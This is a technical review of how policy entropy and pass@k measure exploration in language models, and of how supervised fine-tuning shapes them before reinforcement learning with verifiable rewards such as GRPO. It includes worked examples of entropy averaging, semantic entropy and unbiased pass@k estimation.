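# Policy entropy and pass@k as measures of exploration in language models, and how supervised fine-tuning changes them before reinforcement learning

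## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and what exploration means here

Policy entropy and pass@k measure how varied a language model's answers are. Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers use both to judge how well a reasoning model can explore, which roughly means how likely it is to find correct solutions when it samples answers.

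Developers usually build such a model in three stages. They pre-train it on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate worked solutions. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train it on problems whose answers a program can check. RLVR uses only answers the model itself produces, so it may be limited by which answers SFT has made likely or unlikely.

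### Tokens, temperature and the policy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt and the text produced so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end-of-response token or reaches a length limit.

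Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, τ. A token v with logit z(v) gets the probability

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 gives the first token 87% and leaves the third with less than 2%, while a temperature of 2 brings them to about 51%, 31% and 19%. The order of the tokens stays the same throughout. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token wins every time, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

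*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. The policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, is the language model itself. The next state is the old text with one more token on the end, so all the randomness comes from the policy, whereas a robot's surroundings may also respond unpredictably to its actions. A complete response sampled from the policy is called a rollout.

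The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This product becomes very small for long responses. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so the model will seldom repeat it word for word. The model may still reach the correct answer often, because the probability of doing so is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in that answer.

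### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, developers collect demonstrations: prompts paired with example responses, which for reasoning models usually come from a stronger model called the teacher. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that these responses become more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-probability of the demonstration y given the prompt x,

−log π(y | x) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

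where π is the policy and the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The average of this quantity over the data is the cross-entropy loss. Pre-training uses the same objective on raw text. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.9 under the model adds 0.11 to the loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections fall on the tokens that the model was least likely to write.

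This loss does not account for correctness or for any response outside the data. Since the probabilities at each position add up to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated token lowers the combined probability of the others. If the teacher solves a quadratic equation by factoring, training on that solution will tend to make the opening words of other methods less likely at the same point, even where those methods work equally well. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) observe that cross-entropy training continues to raise the probability of responses the model has already learned, which can lower the probability of other useful ones. But SFT can also take a solution that the model would almost never have written and make it common.

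### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems without showing it demonstrations. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score responses. *Tulu 3* replaced this model with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with a known one; for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

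A widely used algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts from the current policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model, describes using 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1, with 32 questions in each training step. The checker gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

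Take a group of eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 incorrect | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probabilities of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers those in the six incorrect ones, in proportion to the advantage. A rare success gets a much stronger push than a routine one. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, whereas if seven had been correct, each would have received 0.38. The method doesn't identify which step made a solution right, so an abandoned detour gets the same push as the decisive idea in the same response.

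Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too fast. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once its ratio to the probability at sampling time passes a set limit. A penalty term discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, often the SFT model the run started from. The algorithm then samples new rollouts from the updated policy and repeats the process. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps for one of its models.

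*DeepSeekMath* also describes SFT and GRPO with a single formula, in which each update follows the gradient of a response's log-probability, multiplied by a weight. In SFT, the responses come from a dataset and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, the policy generates the responses, and the weight depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. Exploration therefore matters in GRPO but hardly arises in SFT, which can teach a solution that the model had no realistic chance of writing. GRPO can only reweight what the current policy produces, although over thousands of rounds this may move the policy far from its starting point.

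### What exploration means in this setting

Reinforcement learning often encourages exploration deliberately. An agent in a maze, for example, may earn a bonus for entering rooms it has not visited. Researchers have tried similar novelty bonuses on language models, along with tree search and other methods. But GRPO needs no such bonus, and Yang and colleagues find that exploration in the usual training methods comes mainly from the random sampling of tokens.

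It does need a correct response among the rollouts. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls exploration a key bottleneck in RLVR because a policy can improve only on attempts it has already sampled. If all eight rollouts in the example had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean of zero, and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update. Eight successes would also have contributed nothing. With right-or-wrong rewards, only a mixed-outcome group, one with both correct and incorrect rollouts, provides a training signal.

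The sampling budget makes this a practical limit. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will produce a success in only about 1.6% of groups of 16. Success is rarer still on long solutions, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Malladi and colleagues note that practice on easier problems may raise the chance of success on harder ones, so a problem that is out of reach at first may become solvable later. Until such transfer occurs, the initial probability of a correct response determines how much signal there is.

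The word "exploration" covers three properties that need not move together: the randomness of tokens, the variety of reasoning routes, and reach.

Randomness of tokens is how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Temperature controls it directly, and policy entropy summarises it. It is a local property that indicates how open the choice of the next token is, but not where the response is heading. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can keep its token-level uncertainty high by choosing freely among tokens that each look plausible but together lead to invalid reasoning.

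A reasoning route is the sequence of steps a solution takes from problem to answer. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) describes a route's structure without regard to wording, formatting or the identity of the teacher. For example, factoring, completing the square and applying the quadratic formula are three routes to the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, but rewording the factoring solution does not create a new route.

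Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, express this distinction as an exact identity. For correct and soundly reasoned responses, the total uncertainty equals the uncertainty about which strategy the response follows plus the average uncertainty about how it carries out that strategy. For example, a model that always factors, in 100 equally likely phrasings, has greater total uncertainty than a model that picks evenly among the three methods and has one fixed phrasing for each, even though the first model never varies its strategy. Over all responses, correct or not, the identity also includes the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right and the variety among failures. A model that fails in many different ways can therefore score high on a measure of exploration that covers all its responses.

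Reach, also called coverage, is the set of problems that the model can solve within a given number of attempts. Researchers usually estimate it with pass@k at a large k. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of coverage for individual responses that depends on a sampling budget N. A response from the data source falls outside the model's coverage at scale N if the model gives it a probability at least N times smaller than the source does. If few responses fall outside, on the order of N samples from the model are enough to do nearly as well as the source.

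Reach and variety of routes can vary independently. A model that knows three ways to solve a quadratic but none to solve a harder counting problem has varied routes on the first and no reach on the second. A model with one dependable method for each of a thousand kinds of problem would have wide reach but almost no variety. More randomness does not guarantee more of either. A higher temperature flattens every next-token distribution, but what the model has learned determines whether the extra probability goes to another workable method or to an arithmetic slip. Yang and colleagues note that a model can generate many variations of a solution that all follow one high-level strategy.

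Of the three, reach bears most directly on GRPO, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce without a correct rollout. Token randomness and route variety matter because they may increase reach. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that if a model has several ways of solving a problem, one of them may work where the one it uses most often fails. This needs evidence, since the other ways may be worse.

### The open question about the starting point

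SFT sets the distribution from which reinforcement learning starts, and developers have disagreed about whether this helps or hinders. DeepSeek-AI left SFT out of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration. That model's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for DeepSeek-R1 the company added an initial round of fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common practice has been to pick the SFT model with the best benchmark scores and assume that it will also be the best after reinforcement learning. In many companies, separate teams handle SFT and reinforcement learning, each with its own targets.

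The mechanics above are not enough to determine whether that assumption is safe. SFT can make the policy more likely to sample a teacher's solutions, which creates a learning signal where there was none. It can also concentrate the policy on one way of writing and solving, making other correct solutions unlikely to appear in a group of 16 rollouts. Reinforcement learning then changes the distribution again over hundreds or thousands of steps. It might erase the differences that SFT made, or amplify them because GRPO reinforces whatever succeeds early.

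The first question is whether a developer's choices during SFT (how long to train, on which demonstrations, with which loss) change exploration, and in which of its senses. The second is whether policy entropy or pass@k, measured on the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, can detect the change. Reinforcement learning is expensive, so a reliable measure would help developers avoid running it on poor starting points. The third is whether any of this still affects the finished model, in its ordinary accuracy or in the range of problems it can solve.

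## Policy entropy: how it is defined and measured

Researchers broadly agree on how to measure the uncertainty of a single next-token distribution, but they average it differently over positions, responses and prompts, so two published values of policy entropy are often not comparable. Even when measured carefully, policy entropy does not show whether a model varies its reasoning or only its wording.

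### From one token to a whole response

The token entropy at position t of a response is

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the policy's probability for token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each. The likely token contributes about 0.095 and each unlikely one about 0.15, for a total of about 0.39 nats. If the model were certain of the next token, the entropy would be zero. An even choice between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and an even choice among all 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give about 11.8. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 1.5 for the distribution above and exactly 2 for the even choice between two tokens.

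Wang, Yu and colleagues (*Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, 2025) stress that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the word the model draws there. The word "so" may be one of several likely options in one sentence and nearly certain in another.

Policy entropy is the average of the token entropies over responses that the model samples for a set of prompts. Token entropies also add up to the entropy of whole responses, H(Y | x), whose definition involves a sum over every possible response to the prompt x. There are far too many responses to go through, but the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. From this follows the chain rule,

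H(Y | x) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T],

where E is the average over responses sampled from the policy and T is the length of each response, including its end-of-response token. To estimate the left-hand side, one samples some responses, adds up the token entropies along each and averages the totals. A single response is not enough, because each token the model draws changes the distributions that come after it.

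The entropy of a whole response grows with its length. A policy that averages 0.25 nats per token over responses of 1,000 tokens has a response entropy of 250 nats, the same as a uniform choice among roughly 10¹⁰⁸ responses. No mathematics problem has that many solutions, so nearly all of this variety must come from wording, notation, the order of minor steps, and mistakes.

### Why the average is hard to interpret

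Suppose that in a 100-token response, 98 tokens are certain and two are even choices between two options. The first choice is whether to factor a quadratic or apply the formula, and the second is whether to check the roots by substitution or by their sum. The policy has four equally likely responses and a response entropy of 1.39 nats. Its mean token entropy is only 0.014 nats, which could suggest that the model has almost no choices left.

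Suppose instead that the two open positions are choices between "so" and "thus" and between "gives" and "yields". The mean entropy is again 0.014 nats, but there is only one route. This is the token-level version of Yu and colleagues' distinction between uncertainty about strategy and uncertainty about how to carry it out.

Response length also affects mean entropy. If fine-tuning taught the first model to add 100 tokens of fixed formatting to every response, its mean entropy would halve to 0.007 nats, though its four routes would be as likely as before. SFT often changes the length and layout of responses, so a fall in mean entropy after SFT does not by itself show that the model has lost alternatives.

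### Choices that change the number

The entropy at a position depends on the text before it. In studies of reinforcement learning, the model usually generates this text itself, as in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The alternative is teacher forcing, in which researchers feed the model an existing response and record its next-token distribution at each position. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses teacher forcing to compare a base model with a heavily fine-tuned version of it on the same responses and find the positions where their entropies differ most.

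Measuring entropy on a fixed text lets researchers compare two checkpoints position by position, but the text may take the model into situations it would never reach on its own. Measuring it on the model's own samples covers the situations that reinforcement learning will involve. But two checkpoints write different texts, so a difference in their average entropy may come from the texts as well as from the distributions.

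Some researchers measure entropy over only part of the response. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measure it at the first position after the prompt, which requires no sampling. *E3-TIR* (2026), a study of models that use tools while reasoning, uses only the first 20 generated tokens when comparing branches that start at different turns. Neither measurement includes choices made far into a solution.

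Temperature changes the measured entropy even when the model and text stay the same. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 1.02 at 2. Temperature also affects which responses the model writes, and therefore which positions are included in the average. Wang and colleagues include the temperature in their definition of entropy and sample at 1.0.

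Averaging entropy over all tokens gives long responses more weight, while averaging within each response first weights all responses equally. Hao and colleagues sum the token entropies of all rollouts for a prompt and divide by the total number of tokens. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, take the mean within each response and then average those means. If a response of 100 tokens has a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and one of 900 tokens has a mean of 0.1, averaging by token gives 0.14 nats and averaging by response gives 0.30.

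Policy entropy also depends on the prompts. A model may have low entropy on school arithmetic and higher entropy on olympiad problems. Hao and colleagues estimate policy entropy from their training problems and find that the estimate carries over well to unseen test problems. This supports using the estimate for similar problems, but it does not support comparing entropy between mathematics and programming.

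| Work | Text before each position | Positions | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Model's own responses | All | Competition mathematics |
| Hao and colleagues | Model's own responses | All, averaged by token | Training problems |
| Xu and colleagues | Model's own responses | All, averaged by response | Mathematics training problems |
| Liu and colleagues | Existing responses | Those where two models differ most | Calibration set |
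| Aphale and Liu | Prompt only | First | 40 programming problems |
| *E3-TIR* | Model's own responses | First 20 generated tokens | Tasks with tool use |

Xu and colleagues, for example, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, starts reinforcement learning with an entropy of about 0.25 nats. If another model's entropy were 0.25 nats when measured at the first position, that would not mean the two models are equally uncertain. Comparisons are safest within a single study that keeps all these choices fixed.

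### High-entropy tokens as decision points

Mean entropy does not show which positions contribute most to it. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, answer the problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected more than a million tokens. About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had one above 0.672. The top fifth therefore contributed at least 0.134 nats to the overall mean, while the half below 0.01 contributed at most 0.005. A change in mean entropy will thus mostly reflect changes at a minority of positions.

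Wang and colleagues then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. Words that connect or redirect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", had the highest averages, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. They call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because, in their view, these tokens determine which path the response takes.

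In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose kinds of text that seemed exploratory, then measured their entropy in the answers that Qwen2.5-Base-7B, a model without reasoning training, gave to competition problems. The pivotal words they chose included causal terms such as "because", contrasts such as "although", sequence markers such as "first" and verbs such as "suggest". These words had significantly higher average entropy than the remaining tokens. So did sentences in which the model reflects on its own work, which the team identified by keywords such as "verify" and "check".

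Cheng and colleagues also looked at behaviour that was rare before reinforcement learning. They converted every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance from each of the trained model's sentences to its five nearest neighbours among the base model's sentences. They counted the most distant 10% as rare, and these sentences also had higher entropy. A parallel analysis of a smaller fine-tuned model on programming problems gave consistent results.

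These are correlations, and high entropy at connecting words may reflect style as much as strategy. Connecting words often open a clause, where many phrasings fit. For example, "however" and "but" can introduce the same objection.

Wang and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and for all other tokens, holding one group at 1 while changing the other. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at those positions improved the scores, whereas raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense. Part of this contrast is expected, because where one token already has a probability of 0.999, a lower temperature changes almost nothing and a higher one mainly lets in tokens that don't fit. The improvement at the high-entropy positions is more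 informative, since it suggests that some of the less likely options there were worth trying.

The team also ran reinforcement learning with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with updates from all tokens.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |
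| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |

Updating the 8B model using only the other 80% of tokens led to much worse performance. Near-certain tokens produce small updates because, at a temperature of 1, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. This helps explain why leaving those tokens out does little harm. It does not explain the gains in the two larger models, and those gains are the better evidence that high-entropy positions matter for learning.

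High token entropy marks places where the text can vary, but the solution takes a different course at only some of them. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) tests this more directly by having a model grow trees of solutions, splitting a partial solution into several continuations. With a fixed amount of compute, splitting at the highest-entropy tokens produced the most varied neighbouring branches, but the variety stayed within a narrow stretch of the solution and the pass rate was low. Splitting according to the entropy of whole sentences gave the highest pass rate and reduced variety only slightly.

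### Semantic entropy

One way to remove the effect of wording is to group responses by meaning before computing the entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed this measure, called semantic entropy, to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might give a different answer on the next attempt. If a model is asked for the capital of France, semantic entropy counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as one outcome, whereas ordinary entropy counts them as three.

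To compute semantic entropy, the method samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, and puts two in the same cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other. The entropy is −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the probability of cluster C. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, and ordinary entropy scored 0.691, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The method cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, and it depends on the clustering. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

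For mathematics, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule and groups responses that end in the same answer. If five of eight responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, and each response counts equally, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Cao and colleagues instead weight each response by its probability under the model. For long solutions, this can give one response nearly all the weight, because a difference of 10 nats in log-probability makes one response about 22,000 times as probable as another.

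Grouping responses by final answer ignores differences in reasoning as well as wording. Semantic entropy is therefore zero when a model solves a quadratic correctly by three methods, and high when it makes a different arithmetic slip each time. On problems with a single correct answer, it indicates how much the model's answers disagree, which is useful for judging difficulty. Cao and colleagues use it to order training problems from easy to hard.

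The same applies to the number of distinct final answers in a group of rollouts, which *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as evidence of diversity. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, reports that answer entropy, variation in rewards, and the share of groups that provide a useful comparison were all lower after SFT. Reporting all three helps because rewards vary only when some of the answers are right.

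### Measuring diversity directly

Researchers can also compare the responses themselves. The comparisons that need the least computation are based on shared words. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compare correct responses by the Jaccard distance between their bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. This distance is one minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct bigrams that appear in both. "We factor the quadratic" and "we factor the polynomial" share two of four bigrams, so their distance is 0.5, although they describe the same step. N-gram distances like this one measure how much the wording varies, which is only weak evidence of how much the solution methods vary.

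Diversity measures based on embeddings depend less on exact wording. The tree-search study above computes the average distance between the embeddings of branches that start at the same point. *E3-TIR* clusters the embeddings of whole reasoning paths and counts the clusters. Both measures depend on which texts the embedding model places close together, and a change of topic or tone may move an embedding as far as a change of method does.

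Other measures try to describe how a solution reaches its answer. Zhang and colleagues use fixed rules to label the steps of a solution, then summarise how often each kind of step occurs, where it occurs and which kind follows which. Computing this "fingerprint" requires no language model and can be done on ordinary processors for collections of more than two million solutions, though they note that it can still pick up differences in wording. *LaDi-RL* (2026) instead reports the share of sampled solutions that GPT-5 classifies as distinct strategies. This comes closest to what a mathematician would mean by a different method, but it costs more and is subject to GPT-5's errors.

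Rollouts are easier to compare directly when the task has a clear structure. *Search-E1* (2026) trains a model that looks up information with a search engine, so each rollout can be reduced to its sequence of searches. The paper counts the distinct sequences and the distinct first queries, and computes how many edits would turn one sequence into another. Over one round of training on a 3-billion-parameter model, all three measures followed mean token entropy closely. Entropy can therefore be a reasonable stand-in for variety while one model is trained with one procedure, but this result does not establish that entropy correctly ranks models with different training data or response formats.

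### Entropy and correctness

Entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the likely token might continue a sound argument while the other two are errors. If the likely token were an error and one of the others continued the argument, the entropy would still be 0.39 nats. The two cases are very different for reinforcement learning, because the first policy succeeds at this step 90% of the time and the second only 5%.

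Measurements on real responses show the same problem. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, compared correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and found that their mean entropies largely overlapped. Changes in entropy within a response were more informative. Incorrect solutions had 1.7 to 3.6 times as many spikes, defined as steady rises over several tokens or sharp rebounds after a stretch of low entropy. Using these spikes to weight votes among 16 candidate answers gave 60.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for votes weighted by mean entropy. However, their score counts spikes without dividing by response length, so a long response can score badly just for being long.

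A rise in entropy may likewise add failures as easily as solutions. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter model had a token entropy of 0.281, and repeated sampling raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 13.7 points over a single attempt. More fine-tuning lowered the entropy to 0.184, but the gain from repeated sampling grew to 15.3 points. The gain shrank to 11.2 points only after very long training had lowered the entropy to 0.024.

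*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a similar mismatch during reinforcement learning, where several methods for diversifying rollouts raised entropy substantially without a matching gain in reasoning performance. The study also measures diversity among only the correct rollouts, so differences among incorrect rollouts don't affect the score. This measure requires at least two correct rollouts per problem, so it can't assess diversity on problems the model almost never solves.

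Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, define exploration as making correct solutions more probable in regions where the base model rarely samples, and so extending the set of problems the policy can solve. They therefore measure exploration by pass@128 rather than entropy.

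## Pass@k: how it is estimated and how it relates to the learning signal

Unlike policy entropy, pass@k depends on whether answers are correct. When k equals the number of rollouts in a GRPO group, pass@k is the expected share of problems on which the group contains at least one success. But pass@k averages over problems that may have very different success rates, and it does not reflect how the model reached its answers.

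### From success rates to pass@k

Let p be the model's success rate on one problem, meaning the probability that a single sampled response is correct. The probability that k independent responses all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average, over all problems, of the probability that at least one succeeds:

pass@k = mean of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ].

For k = 1 this is the mean of p, or ordinary accuracy.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the metric standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. They ran the model's code against tests instead of comparing it with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem, where a problem counted as solved if any sample passed the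 tests.

The paper shows three of these problems, on which a Codex model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the following values for them.

| Success rate | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Mean of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Between k = 10 and k = 100, most of the increase comes from the hardest problem. A problem has about a 63% chance of being solved when k = 1/p, which is 200 attempts for the hardest problem here. Differences between models at large k therefore depend mostly on problems they rarely solve.

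Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples help when only one has to be right. Evaluation and training often use different settings. For example, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) computes pass@k at a temperature of 0.6 and leaves out the least likely tokens, whereas GRPO runs commonly sample at 1. A pass@k estimate of how often GRPO will find a correct rollout should use the same sampling settings as the GRPO run.

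### Estimating pass@k from samples

The true success rates are unknown, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest way is to draw exactly k responses per problem and check whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one. The team used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

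Suppose 2 of 16 responses are correct and k is 8. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight responses, and 3,003 of them leave out both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 0.767. The shortcut of estimating p as 2/16 and putting it into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − 0.875⁸, or only 0.656.

The shortcut is equivalent to drawing eight responses from the 16 with replacement. Some draws repeat a response, which leaves fewer distinct chances of success, so the shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. For example, if p is 0.5 and k is 2, the true value is 0.75. With two samples, the shortcut gives 0 when both fail, 0.75 when one succeeds and 1 when both do, for an expected value of 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, for an expected value of 0.75.

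An unbiased estimate can still be far off on a single problem. If the true success rate in the example with 16 responses is 0.125, then pass@8 is 0.656, and the shortcut happens to be exact. The unbiased estimator would give 0 if none of the 16 responses were correct, 0.5 for one, 0.767 for two and 0.9 for three. Its average over many sets of 16 responses would be 0.656. Because its errors go in both directions, they tend to cancel over a benchmark of many problems, whereas the shortcut's downward bias does not.

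### What the average hides

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with the same pass@1 to show how little we can learn from average accuracy. One model has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. The other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| Split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

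For a given average accuracy, pass@k is highest when all problems have the same success rate and lowest when every success rate is 0 or 1. Any gain from pass@1 to pass@k comes from problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The ranking of two models can also change with k. A model that always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@k of 0.4 for any k. A model with a success rate of 0.1 on every problem scores only 0.1 at k = 1, but reaches 0.41 at k = 5 and overtakes the first model. This is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values from 1 to 256, which the paper estimates from 256 samples per problem. A histogram of the success rates, which Huo and colleagues plot for a model before and after GRPO, directly shows how they vary across problems.

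A high pass@k does not imply varied reasoning either, because the metric ignores the diversity of correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes.

### When a group of rollouts carries a signal

GRPO gets a signal only from mixed-outcome groups, so how often a prompt provides one depends on its success rate. In a group of g rollouts, the probability that all succeed is pᵍ, and the probability that all fail is (1 − p)ᵍ. The group is therefore mixed with probability

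1 − pᵍ − (1 − p)ᵍ.

The learning signal is related to pass@k through the share of mixed groups. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses the name pass^k for the probability that all k attempts succeed. The expected share of mixed groups over a set of prompts is pass@g minus pass^g. This share is nearly equal to pass@g on hard prompts, where the model almost never succeeds every time. On easy prompts, pass@g overstates the signal because it also counts groups in which every rollout is correct.

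The variance of the rewards within a group indicates how strong the signal is. If a fraction r of the group is correct, the variance is r(1 − r). The expected value of r is p, and the expected value of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives an expected variance of

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

| Success rate | Mixed groups, g = 8 | Mixed groups, g = 16 | Expected variance, g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
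| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 0.009 |
| 0.083 | 50% | 75% | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 0.079 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 0.009 |

Aphale and Liu do not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the variance of the rewards measures the advantages' average squared size. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which makes the signal less sensitive to the balance of correct and incorrect rollouts in the group. Huo and colleagues use a form of the objective that multiplies the contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts by the standard deviation of the rewards. This factor is 0.5 for a group of eight with four successes and 0.33 for a group of eight with one. A single success therefore still produces a sizeable update, and the main difficulty is getting one.

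Aphale and Liu also calculate the success rate below which more than half of all groups carry no signal, by setting pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ equal to one half. The threshold is 0.083 for groups of eight and 0.042 for groups of 16. It is roughly 0.69 divided by the group size g, so doubling the group size only halves it. By symmetry, most groups also carry no signal when the success rate is above 0.917 for groups of eight or 0.958 for groups of 16, because all the rollouts tend to be correct.

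These formulas apply to one prompt at a time. With eight rollouts, the uniform model produces mixed groups 99.2% of the time. The split model never produces one, because each of its prompts has a success rate of 0 or 1, so GRPO would learn nothing from it. Putting its mean accuracy of 0.5 into the formulas would wrongly give 99.2% for the split model too.

A calculation from mean accuracy gives the highest share of mixed groups possible at that accuracy, because variation in success rates between prompts lowers the share. The expected variance can be corrected exactly, since the mean of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p across prompts, where m is the mean accuracy. In the split model, both terms are 0.25, so the expected variance is zero.

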